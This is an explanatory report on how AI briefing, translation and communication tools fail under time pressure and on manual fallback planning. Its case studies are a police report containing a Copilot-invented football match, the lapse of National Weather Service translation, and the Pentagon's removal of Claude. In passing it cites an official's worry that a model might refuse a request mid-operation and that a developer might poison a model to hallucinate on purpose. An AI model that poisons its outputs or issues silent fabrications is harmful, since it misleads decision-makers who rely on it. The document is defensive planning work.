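# When AI decision support fails under time pressure: contingency plans, manual fallback and training

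## What can fail, and what a fallback has to do

A decision-support tool is software that informs a human decision but does not make it. Many newer tools run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can summarise reports, translate a conversation or draft a message in seconds. That speed appeals to people who have only minutes or hours to decide, and it makes losing the tool partway through a decision a problem worth planning for.

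The planning depends on the *decision window*, the time between learning that a decision is needed and the last moment at which it can take effect. The window may be a minute or two for a dispatcher with a caller on the line, or an evening for a military staff. A *fallback* is the arrangement for continuing work after the tool fails, either by hand or with another tool. Until the tool is working again, people will often work more slowly, handle less or produce lower-quality work, which is usually called *degraded operation*.

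### Briefing, translation and communication

A briefing tool condenses more material than anyone could read into something a decision-maker can use in time. The best-known example is military. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the 2026 strikes on Iran. More than 20,000 military personnel were already using Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for this kind of work, as of May 2025, according to The Decoder.

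Some emergency call centres now use translation tools. Orleans Parish, which includes New Orleans, was among the first places to use live two-way audio translation on 911 calls, hoping to send crews sooner, according to Route Fifty's *AI-driven 911 translation saves first responders time, money* (2023). NMRECC, a regional centre in Massachusetts, began using a similar system in July 2026. The dispatcher types in English, the caller hears a voice in their own language, and the dispatcher receives the caller's reply as translated audio and text. That August, the centre announced a successful call (NMRECC, 2026), but it came in on a police business line, so it is evidence that the mechanism works but not yet that it works in an emergency.

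Communication tools carry, condense or draft messages. Sumter County, Florida, takes about 80,000 emergency calls a year, and an AI system transcribes and summarises them all, according to its 911 coordinator in McDowell News' *Emergency assistance*. The system also flags phrases such as "cardiac arrest", so a crew can leave while the call-taker is still asking questions. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) describes how keyword detection in Hamilton County, Tennessee, alerts supervisors to critical calls so they can listen live.

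An early mistake in any of this work can affect later steps. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians and followed an emergency from the call through the drive and the scene to the handover at the hospital. Paramedics form their first picture of a scene on the way there, from what the dispatcher has passed on. If a translation tool has garbled the call, the crew arrives with a mistaken idea of what has happened.

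### Four kinds of failure

In an *outage*, the tool visibly stops answering because the connection drops, the login fails, or the model refuses the request. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said this possibility alarmed him after the January 2026 raid on Venezuela. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’ when defense leaders realized how...* (Ma, 2026) quotes him asking "what if this software went down" or some guardrail triggered a refusal in the next such fight.

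*Slow degradation* means that the tool keeps answering, but its answers get worse over days or weeks. Anthropic, a vendor, gives one of the fullest accounts in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). On 5 August 2025 a fault began sending about 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers. Users complained, but their complaints looked like ordinary feedback, and the company opened an investigation only in late August. The share peaked at 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. By then two more bugs with different symptoms had appeared, and the company's own tests had not detected the problems users were describing.

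Users also struggled to recognise the fault. If the 0.8% of requests affected had been spread evenly, a person making 50 requests a day would have met one about every two and a half days, which nobody could have told from bad luck. But once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later ones tended to go there too, so some people had a run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong.

It happened again the following spring, for different reasons. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) attributes six weeks of complaints about Anthropic's coding assistant to three unrelated changes, each affecting a different group of users on a different schedule. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* dates the last fix to 20 April. Neither episode involved an emergency tool, but a duty officer is unlikely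 to establish within an hour that a product has got worse if its vendor needs weeks to do so.

A *silent error* occurs when the tool keeps answering but gives a wrong answer. A brief might leave out the one report that mattered, or a call summary might give the wrong street. Slow degradation often reaches the user as a string of silent errors, but a tool that is working properly can also get an answer wrong. Silent errors can also be deliberate. Ma reports Michael's worry that a rogue developer might "poison the model" or train it to hallucinate on purpose.

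*Withdrawal* is the loss of a working tool because a vendor, a government or the user's own organisation ends access. It can happen with very little warning. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026 barring foreign nationals from two of its models, and concluded that it had to disable both for every customer. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the company announced that access would start to return the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026).

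The notice can also be long. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using the company's technology, but that the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. The Pentagon stopped using it only in the autumn. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the halt after an appeals court sided with the department on 25 September. Six months is enough time to install and test a replacement. But a staff that loses its model at 5:21, in the middle of a brief, is in the same position as in an outage, except that waiting for an engineer to fix the fault won't help.

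An outage is easy to spot because no answer arrives. A silent error gives no such sign, because a language model produces wrong answers as quickly and fluently as right ones. To catch the error, someone has to compare the answer with an independent source, and people often use the tool precisely because they have none. For example, a dispatcher who knows no Spanish has only the tool's English to go on. The dispatcher may still notice an error if the caller protests or the replies stop making sense, but that happens late and depends on luck.

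The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that complete breakdowns are relatively easy to identify, but automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until the trend is past controlling. She advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". She also argued that if an organisation installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the work, a human who must judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable has "an impossible task".

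### The time condition

A fallback is only useful if it finishes before the window closes:

time to notice + time to switch + time to do the work by hand ≤ time left in the decision window

The time available for a fallback runs from the moment the tool fails, which may be well before anyone notices. Suppose a staff has 60 minutes left at that moment. If they take 10 minutes to notice, 10 to switch to the manual procedure and 45 to write the brief by hand, the plan fails because it takes 65 minutes.

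| Plan | Notice | Switch | Brief by hand | Total | Against 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 10 | 10 | 45 | 65 | 5 over |
| Shorter brief | 10 | 10 | 40 | 60 | just fits |
| Earlier notice | 5 | 10 | 45 | 60 | just fits |
| Silent error, noticed halfway | 30 | 10 | 45 | 85 | 25 over |

Both repairs leave no slack, and since nobody knows the length of a real window to the minute, a sensible plan would aim for a total well under 60 minutes. The bottom row is more worrying because every minute of late notice reduces the time for the brief. A staff that discovers a silent error at the half-hour has 20 minutes for a 45-minute job. It may also have to start from nothing, because a silent error makes all the earlier output suspect, whereas output from before an outage is still usable.

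Each term in the sum is bigger than it looks. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has a method for estimating how likely a human action is to fail, which divides the action into detection, understanding, decision, execution and coordination between teams. In the time condition, "noticing" covers both detection and understanding, because staff must see that something is odd and then work out that the tool is at fault and not the world. Switching covers a decision and a good deal of coordination. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025) point out in *Human Resilience in the AI Era* that detection has limited value when nobody has the authority to pause the system, and that the person best able to help may be busy elsewhere when needed. If only the shift commander may order the change and is on another call, the 10 minutes for switching could easily be 20.

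Switching from AI translation to a human interpreter can take all the time available in an emergency call. Monica Million, a former emergency call-taker and past president of the National Emergency Number Association, said in a webinar that most interpretation services have "a several-minute delay", according to a Police1 write-up. The write-up promotes AI translation, so her estimate deserves some caution. If it is right, a human interpreter is a workable fallback when a caller is reporting a burglary from last night, but would join too late to help a caller whose child has stopped breathing.

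The time to do the work by hand also depends on who is doing it. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. If the 45 minutes for the brief assumes a writer who has followed events all evening, someone new to the raw material might need 60 to 75 minutes, which would use up the window even before adding the time to notice the failure. That estimate is probably too high, since people learn a situation partly by writing it up. Still, a planner who timed the brief with a well-informed writer has underestimated how long it would take someone new to the events.

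Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response for any fault that unfolds within seconds. If none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued that nobody should build the plant. For slower faults, she thought operators could "buy time" with manual responses practised until they became second nature.

### The people who take over

Four terms describe what happens to people who work with automation, and each bears on the time condition.

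*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. For example, an officer might send a convoy along the route in the AI's brief despite having a report that a bridge on it is closed. The bias makes people slower to notice a failure, and haste seems to make it worse. Hou and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to observe before receiving it.

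An *automation surprise* occurs when an automated system does something its user didn't expect and can't immediately explain, such as rejecting a type of request it had accepted all day. The user knows at once that something is wrong but loses time working out what.

People are *out of the loop* when they have been watching a tool's results instead of working through the material, and so no longer have an up-to-date picture of the situation. Hou and colleagues describe this effect in operators monitoring automated systems, who detect failures more slowly than people doing the task themselves.

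*Return-to-manual performance* is how well people do a task by hand just after losing the automation they had been using. It suffers when their skills are out of practice and when they don't know enough about the current situation. A refresher course can restore the skills, but it can't supply the facts of a particular emergency. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) lists a reduced ability to intervene when systems fail among the effects of deskilling, but it synthesizes existing research and adds no new measurement of how large the loss is.

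Bainbridge argued that designers leave people the tasks they cannot work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest, and that automating the routine work removes the practice that would have prepared people for them. Skills fade without use, and people are slow to recall knowledge they seldom need. Yet a takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, so the person taking over needs to be more skilled and less loaded than average, and is likely to be neither. Bainbridge also feared that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. In what she called perhaps the final irony, she concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

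Her paper is an argument based on the research of its time, which was mostly about people controlling physical processes. Writing a brief is a different skill from steadying a chemical reactor, and how fast it fades is an empirical question. The same problem still arises, because staff who let a model read the reports get less practice at reading them.

People who accept all this still disagree about the remedy. Some would keep staff practised enough to do the work by hand. Others would keep backup tools and switch to them when the main one fails, which engineers call *failover*. Michael gave this reason for wanting several AI companies on the same terms: "I need redundancy." The danger in that plan is *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables both the main tool and its backup. A third group would rely less on the tool to begin with, so that losing it does less harm. Which of them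 is right depends largely on four questions of fact: whether people notice a failure in time, whether unaided skills last without use, whether *AI-off drills* (exercises in which staff work with the tool deliberately removed or made unreliable) prepare them for a real failure, and whether staff can handle the tool's workload by hand.

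## How briefing, translation and communication tools have failed in use

Public records are detailed enough to trace three failures in 2025 and 2026 from beginning to end. An English police force included a nonexistent football match in a safety briefing. The US National Weather Service lost the software that translated its storm warnings. The Pentagon removed Claude from its systems during a war. The police case was a silent error, and the other two were withdrawals.

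### The football match that never happened

Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, were due to play the Israeli side Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. Before the match, the city's Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the council on crowd safety, had to consider whether Maccabi's fans could attend. The panel relied on West Midlands Police for information about the risk. The police gave great weight to events in Amsterdam, where there had been serious disorder around a Maccabi match a year earlier.

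Two inquiries have reconstructed what the police told the panel. The Home Affairs Committee, a committee of MPs, published *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), and Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, wrote *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) as a letter to the Home Secretary. Someone in the force had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to search for background. The committee saw evidence that nobody had authorised this.

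Officers first briefed the panel aloud on 7 October, and Cooke was satisfied that this briefing was not materially inaccurate. The panel's chair asked for a clearer rationale. A police commander replied on 10 October with a letter containing several false or slanted claims about Amsterdam, and the committee concluded that some of the letter's questionable material came from an AI search. The panel met again on 16 October and advised giving Maccabi no tickets. After heavy public criticism, the chair asked for the evidence in writing, and the force supplied a longer report for a meeting on 24 October. The force wrote in this report that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. That match never took place, and one police interviewee told Cooke's inspectors that it was "an AI hallucination".

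The hallucinated match reached the panel eight days after the panel had decided on the ban, so it can't have caused the original decision. Some accounts still blame it, including the summary in OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated. The errors in the letter of 10 October are harder to rule out as a cause. Cooke found that officers did not repeat them aloud on 16 October, but he thought the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

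Copilot probably strengthened a case that the force had already begun to make. The force turned against admitting away fans after it spoke to Dutch police on 1 October and read official Dutch reports. On 8 October, two days before the faulty letter, the commander asked the panel to review away fans' attendance. Both inquiries gave confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, as an explanation for the force's assessment. An assistant that quickly supplies plausible supporting detail is risky for people who already favour one conclusion.

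The invented match appeared alongside errors that people seem to have made without software. The force wrote that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam. The force had recorded about 2,000 in its own files, and Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption". The force also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into the river. The Dutch police said instead that an apparently pro-Palestinian group had thrown a Maccabi supporter into a canal. A panel member reading the report could not tell which of these claims came from software and which came from an officer's memory.

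No one appears to have noticed the invented West Ham match before the real match took place. On 23 November, after speaking to the Dutch police, the Sunday Times questioned the force's account of events in Amsterdam. When the MPs asked Guildford about the West Ham match on 1 December, he attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. He corrected this in a letter on 12 January. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, but others in the force already knew about Copilot when he answered on 6 January.

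The panel had 13 days left when it received the written report. The first public challenge to the report came after 30 days, and the force took 80 days to acknowledge where the match had come from. Noticing the error took far longer than the time available, so rewriting the report faster would not have helped.

A manual check against a list of past fixtures would have caught the error in minutes, and the force already held the Dutch reports that contradicted the story about the river. It also had an intelligence unit to validate such material, but Cooke found that some of the report had never passed through the unit and that the officer responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing it. The committee also criticised the panel for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards.

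The force was under some time pressure, as Aston Villa had asked to bring the meeting of 16 October forward and there were at most eight days to write the report. Eight days is still far longer than a dispatcher or a military staff can usually expect, so the case is evidence against the assumption that people will catch silent errors if they have time. We can't infer how often people miss such errors from a single case, especially one in which the officers had an incentive to believe what they read.

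The errors could also have spread from the briefing to public messages. An officer told the inspectors that the force had drawn its key media messages from the written report. Briefing errors commonly spread this way when someone checks the wording of a statement but takes its facts from a document they assume somebody else has checked.

The ban stood. Guildford stepped down, Sky Sports reported, and the force apologised and suspended Copilot, according to the OECD summary. Suspending the tool removes one source of false claims but does not address the officers' failure to check, which would also have let through a false claim from a website or a colleague.

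### Storm warnings in English only

A weather warning helps households decide whether to take shelter, and in a tornado they have only minutes to decide. Until late 2023 the National Weather Service translated its products by hand, which it called labour-intensive and unsustainable, according to O'Malley (2025), in *National Weather Service no longer translating products, putting non-English speakers at risk*. It then switched to software from Lilt, an AI company. Eos reported that Lilt worked with forecasters to make the software translate weather terms accurately into Spanish, simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. The five-year contract was worth $5.8 million and came up for renewal every spring, and the translations served about 30 cities and metropolitan areas, according to *US Weather Service Set to Halt Foreign-Language Forecasts* (2025).

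The translation contract lapsed on 1 April 2025. A duty meteorologist posted a one-sentence notice that the agency had paused automated translation "until further notice". Nothing was wrong with the software, and forecasters knew immediately that they had lost it. It is less clear whether the public knew. MultiLingual's *No Habla Weather* criticizes the agency for giving no public notice, but Eos reproduces the text of one. Both accounts can be broadly right, because the notice was an administrative message in English that the people who most needed it were unlikely to read.

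Severe weather was threatening large parts of the country that week, according to PBS News. Most of the affected audience had to fall back on the English warnings. The agency had translated by hand less than two years earlier, so in principle it could have done so again. But an internal memo seen by Grist showed that offices in the southern region, home to 77 million people, had stopped Spanish translations on weather radio and did not plan to return to the previous method. An employee told Grist that the reason was workload, at a time when the agency faced staff cuts.

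That reason is believable given the number of alerts. The employee said that Lilt's software had translated hundreds of thousands of them. If that means at least 200,000 over a year and a half, the average is more than 350 a day, with far more on the worst storm days. But the agency could have translated only the warnings that tell people to take shelter immediately, and left routine forecasts in English until the software came back. That would have required a list of priority warnings and bilingual staff on shift before 1 April, because no one can organise either during a tornado.

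The date of the lapse was predictable because the contract came up for renewal each spring. A calendar reminder could have prompted the agency to arrange a substitute a month earlier, which makes this case more useful to planners than a sudden breakdown. Paperwork could also have prolonged the loss. Agency employees told PBS News that if no one signed a new contract within 30 days, the project would have to seek new bids and would be difficult to restart.

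MultiLingual describes the stop as temporary, with no immediate alternative in place. How much the stop harmed people is hard to establish. A family that misses a warning because it came in the wrong language does not usually tell the weather service, and if someone is hurt, investigators would have to show that a translation would have reached that person and changed what they did.

### Removing Claude during a war

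The Pentagon had much longer to prepare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set its six-month deadline on 27 February 2026, one day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. According to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026), the period was meant to let Anthropic hand its services over to another provider. The department had to replace a tool that its staff were using in combat operations.

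A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, summarise them and find patterns faster than an analyst could. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral now at a think tank, said in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and might need less than four hours to turn around its next strike. His figures are an informed outsider's estimate. If they are about right, anyone who lost Claude partway through that cycle would have had a few hours to do work that Montgomery said used to take days.

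In a memo dated 6 March, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Only she could grant exemptions, which were limited to mission-critical work with no viable alternative and required a plan for reducing the risk. This arrangement can work for a change planned over months, but it doesn't help an officer who needs an answer within hours.

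How long it takes to replace an AI model depends on which steps one counts. A source close to Palantir, the company that runs Maven, said that swapping one model for another is simple. But a new model needs security approval before it can run on a classified network, and Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, saying that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. In a March Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, the contractor Joe Saunders estimated that recertifying a system after such a replacement would take 12 to 18 months. Maven also contained prompts and workflows that people had built with Anthropic's coding tool, and one source expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of its software. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-March that it would take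 more than a month even to start moving off the products in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

In the meantime, some staff went back to manual work. An official told Reuters that people were in some cases using tools such as Microsoft Excel for jobs they had previously given to Claude, such as querying large datasets. This is direct evidence, but it comes from one anonymous official, who called the change wasteful without saying how much longer the queries took or whether the answers were as good.

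Many others carried on with Claude. Reuters found staff "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency was counting on a settlement before the deadline. One of the BBC's sources later said that Pentagon employees had used Claude throughout the dispute. So for much of the phase-out, these staff fell back on the tool the department had ordered them to give up. They could do this only because the notice was long and the vendor kept the service running. Anthropic's customers did not have that option in the same-day shutdown of 12 June.

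For the rest of its fallback, the department signed contracts for models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, but users disagree about how good these substitutes were. A contractor told Reuters in March that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. In September Emil Michael claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. The models had changed in six months, so both men could be right. But neither offered a measurement, and both had a stake in the answer, since the contractor's colleagues had spent months getting officers used to Claude and Michael had led the negotiations that ended in the break.

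Users can also lose more than model quality when they switch systems. Another official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's general AI platform, which could not build agents (programs that carry out several steps on their own) or access an email inbox. A planner who tested a backup model only by asking it a few questions would miss this loss. Kahn worried that staff who had learned Claude's typical mistakes would keep looking for those while the new model made different ones.

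### When did the Pentagon stop?

Accounts differ on how the phase-out ended. In March a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that his service would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved, that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran, and multiple sources described it as embedded in Maven. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, on MyJoyOnline, reproduces the BBC's report in full.

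Some of this is consistent, since the military services evidently moved at different speeds and, by Michael's own figures, a tenth of the classified work still ran on Claude in September. His claim that *all* of Maven had moved is harder to reconcile, because it would mean Claude was no longer in the system weeks later.

The BBC's sources are probably closer to the truth on this point. There were several of them, and the department announced that use had ended only after the BBC asked it about their accounts. Kahn, speaking under her own name, also took the announcement to mean that removing Claude from the whole system had taken until then. However, most of the sources were anonymous, and at least one had learned about Maven from a demonstration early in the year. The statement that MeriTalk obtained uses the same words as the one given to the BBC, so it probably isn't independent confirmation.

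Even the end date may be less firm than it looked in October. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports a television interview of 20 November in which Michael was asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities", he said, and he also excluded supply-chain work and the uses Anthropic refuses to allow. This is a narrower claim than saying all use has stopped, though he may only have been speaking loosely on live television.

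If 5 October is roughly right, the removal took 220 days, about five and a half weeks more than the six months Hegseth had allowed. It was still much quicker than Saunders had predicted, perhaps because the department rushed the approvals. The department had months of notice, several rival suppliers eager for the contract, and a vendor that kept serving it while suing the department. Few organisations could match those conditions. Davies's memo also disrupted contractors' work by obliging them to drop Anthropic's products from their defence work. In November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that contractors relying on Anthropic's models remained exposed to legal risk and disruption while the company challenged the ruling.

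It is unknown whether any of this affected decisions in the war. Officials have talked about frustration, cost and lost productivity, but they have not said whether a brief arrived late or left something out because its author no longer had Claude.

### Errors that nobody reports

All three cases became public because somebody had a reason to pursue them. The Pentagon's dispute went to court, and weather service employees talked to reporters. The police error surfaced after a ban that had become a national controversy. Hardly any police briefing gets as much scrutiny as this one did. Cooke's inspectors reviewed about 200 documents and held 20 interviews, and the MPs questioned the force twice.

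Few silent errors are known, but many more could have gone unnoticed. Suppose a police force produces 1,000 AI-assisted documents a year, ten of them contain an invented fact that no one in the force catches, and outsiders check five of the 1,000 thoroughly enough to find such an error. On average, they would find one every 20 years. The real odds of detection may be better, because controversial documents attract more scrutiny and may also contain more errors, since they are often written to defend a decision already made.

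Withdrawals and outages are much easier to count than faulty outputs, so a tally of published incidents will overstate their share of all failures. The distortion is probably worst in classified work. At Montgomery's thousand targets a day, one faulty summary per thousand would mean one every day, and the public would be unlikely to hear of it.

| | West Midlands Police | National Weather Service | Pentagon |
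|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool and task** | Copilot, searching for background to a safety briefing | Lilt, translating forecasts and warnings | Claude, summarising intelligence and helping to write briefs |
| **Failure** | Silent error: an invented match and false claims about Amsterdam | Withdrawal: the contract lapsed | Withdrawal: the department ordered the tool's removal |
| **Who noticed, and when** | A newspaper questioned the report after 30 days; the force admitted using AI after 80 | Forecasters, the same day | Everyone, at the start of a six-month phase-out |
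| **Time left** | 13 days from the written report to the match | None before the lapse took effect; minutes in a tornado | Six months to replace the tool; perhaps under four hours between strikes |
| **Fallback** | None, because nobody saw a need for one | English warnings; the southern region declined to resume its earlier method for radio | Excel for some queries, rival models, and continued use of Claude |
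| **Outcome** | The ban stood; the chief constable stepped down | Warnings went untranslated in a week of severe weather; harm unknown | Use reportedly ended after 220 days; effect on decisions unknown |

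## The case for people who can do the work by hand

Written plans cover only the failures that somebody anticipated. A second model can take over if the first is lost, and a calendar reminder would have prevented the lapse of the weather service's translation contract, but neither helps with a failure nobody imagined. People who hold the first of the three positions argue that only practised staff can handle such a failure, because someone who understands the work can improvise another way of doing it. They conclude that being able to work without AI is an operating requirement, like having a working generator, and that an organisation should have to prove it can do so.

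Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, recall that in 2003 American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely on automatic, which had conditioned their operators to trust them. A Defense Science Board task force later found that when the system's assumptions stopped holding, the operators had no way to question the sensor data. This only partly supports the case for practice. Better-practised operators might have been more suspicious, but suspicion would have been of little use without another source of information. A manual plan therefore has to provide independent information as well as skilled people.

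### Practice on ordinary days

*Sooner or Later, Someone Is Going to Need to Think* (2026), a Sources and Methods blog post by a teacher of senior military officers, argues that the skill of working by hand matters every time anyone uses AI, not only in the rare event that it fails. Whoever receives an AI draft has to decide whether it is good enough and what it leaves out, which takes a view of their own. The teacher finds that officers who learned by solving hard problems themselves still catch errors in how the AI frames a problem, though this is one person's impression of a classroom.

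US Army captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe using AI on a brigade staff during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The staff produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each, which the captains say is much faster than most brigades. The AI got unit names wrong, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that mark stages of an advance), invented plausible names for control measures and miscalculated travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat the output as already checked.

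The captains can report only the errors that somebody caught, so we don't know how many got through. They also worked on a connected, unclassified network in what they call a benign environment. Still, a travel time that is wrong by an hour looks normal to anyone who has never worked one out by hand. Even the captains, who tell other brigades to use AI aggressively, want staffs to assume that connectivity will fail and to rehearse planning without the tools.

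The teacher complains that nobody schedules even twenty minutes a day of thinking without the machine. Over 240 working days, that practice would take each person 80 hours, or two working weeks. For a staff of 30, it adds up to about one and a quarter full-time posts. Some of that time would go into real work that had to be done anyway, so less time would be lost than these figures suggest, but an agency already short of people would notice the loss.

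*Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, observes that people in emergencies tend to rely on familiar tools. It advises agencies to build AI into daily tasks so that staff will be comfortable with it in a crisis. But as staff get used to working with AI, they will become less familiar with the manual method they need when it fails.

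The same report advises that emergency managers should clearly understand their tasks without automation before they add AI. Today's staff can do that, but recruits who arrive after the tool is in place won't first learn the tasks without it unless someone arranges for them to. A military educator writing in War on the Rocks reaches the same conclusion about officers' education and wants students to master basic skills before they rely on AI.

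### The 72-hour test

Many organisations say a human can take over if the AI fails. Advocates of manual fallback want them to show it. The test they propose is whether the organisation could keep operating for 72 hours without AI, under pressure, starting this week.

The conditions make the test hard to pass with a written plan alone. Seventy-two hours is nine eight-hour shifts, so an organisation can't get through it by calling in its two most experienced people. Because the test starts this week, the organisation can't rely on new recruits or on a refresher course that staff haven't yet taken. The test has to be under pressure because getting through a quiet weekend would be little evidence that staff could cope with a busy one.

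For decisions that people make within minutes, though, lasting three days without the tool may be easier than switching to manual work safely. A dispatch centre could run well by hand all week and still fail the caller who was on the line when the tool stopped. The test therefore also needs to measure the time from losing the tool to working safely without it. Advocates also ask for this measure, along with error rates without AI and the share of staff who have taken part in an AI-off drill.

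Some researchers and politicians want the armed forces to count such measurements as part of readiness. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, propose that operators take regular turns working without algorithmic support and that commanders treat the results as "a readiness indicator alongside equipment status". They accept that people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, but argue that an emergency leaves no time for relearning. Their paper is theoretical and presents no new data, and they concede that nobody has yet shown that any intervention prevents long-run skill loss.

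Margondai and her colleagues also argue that an organisation that lets its staff lose a skill, then hands them full control when the tool fails, has made them responsible for work they can no longer do. They want responsibility to pass to a person only once that person has shown they can do the job again. This would be hard to apply during a crisis, when nobody will have time to test the duty officer, so organisations have good reason to test people beforehand and keep the results.

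Two bills in the US Senate would require measuring how well people perform without AI. The *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026*, which Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton introduced on 4 June, would make the Pentagon study how AI affects essential skills. Researchers would measure people's performance before they start using AI, while they use it and after they lose it, and then time their recovery. Kelly's companion bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would go straight to regular tests of manual target identification, threat assessment and engagement. A Senate committee has since adopted a Kelly measure on human responsibility for the use of force, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). This helps the general cause but does not make the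 tests law.

In March, Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) found "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep its AI users sharp or even to monitor how AI affects them. A former senior officer suggested that the rush to deploy the models might be why.

### The parts of a fallback plan

The fullest version of the plan is for chemical plants, and it mixes existing safety practice with new proposals.

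| Part of the plan | Already common practice | What advocates would add |
|---|---|---|
| **Triggers** | Safety systems shut equipment down at set pressures or temperatures | Conditions for switching the AI off or treating its output as advice only, including an operator's own doubts |
| **Named person** | Good cyber-incident plans give one role the shutdown decision | The operator on shift may declare an AI emergency; the supervisor decides how long the AI stays off |
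| **Target time** | Automatic safety systems act within seconds | A limit for reaching stable manual control, for example 30 minutes, which staff test in drills |
| **Offline kit** | Written procedures, diagrams and hardwired alarms | A clear list of what disappears with the AI and what remains |
| **Staged return** | Finding the cause and controlling changes before a restart | The AI first runs beside the staff, who keep working by hand |

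Advocates illustrate the plan with a hypothetical exercise. The AI that helps run a distillation column begins to recommend aggressive settings after three years of good results, and the operators switch it off. They expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes but find that it could take much longer, partly because a junior operator has never run it without the AI. The exercise would make a good script for a real drill, but it is not evidence of how long a real plant would need.

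A staff that uses a language model can borrow the structure, but it needs different triggers. For an outage, the trigger could be three failed attempts or three minutes without an answer. For a silent error, it could be one wrong name, number or place in anything that staff have compared with the original. Any team member who can point to a conflict between the tool and another source should also be able to call a halt. The trigger for silent errors works only if somebody makes the comparisons in time, which may not happen.

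Every shift needs someone with the authority to declare that the tool has failed, and a deputy for when that person is on another call. In the chemical plant plan, security staff investigate the fault but cannot veto an urgent safety decision. The same rule suits a crisis staff, because the investigation can usually wait until after the decision.

The target time for doing the task by hand should be the shortest expected decision window, minus the time it takes to notice the failure and switch over, minus some margin. If the plan is only to switch to manual "as soon as possible", nobody can check in advance whether it will fail.

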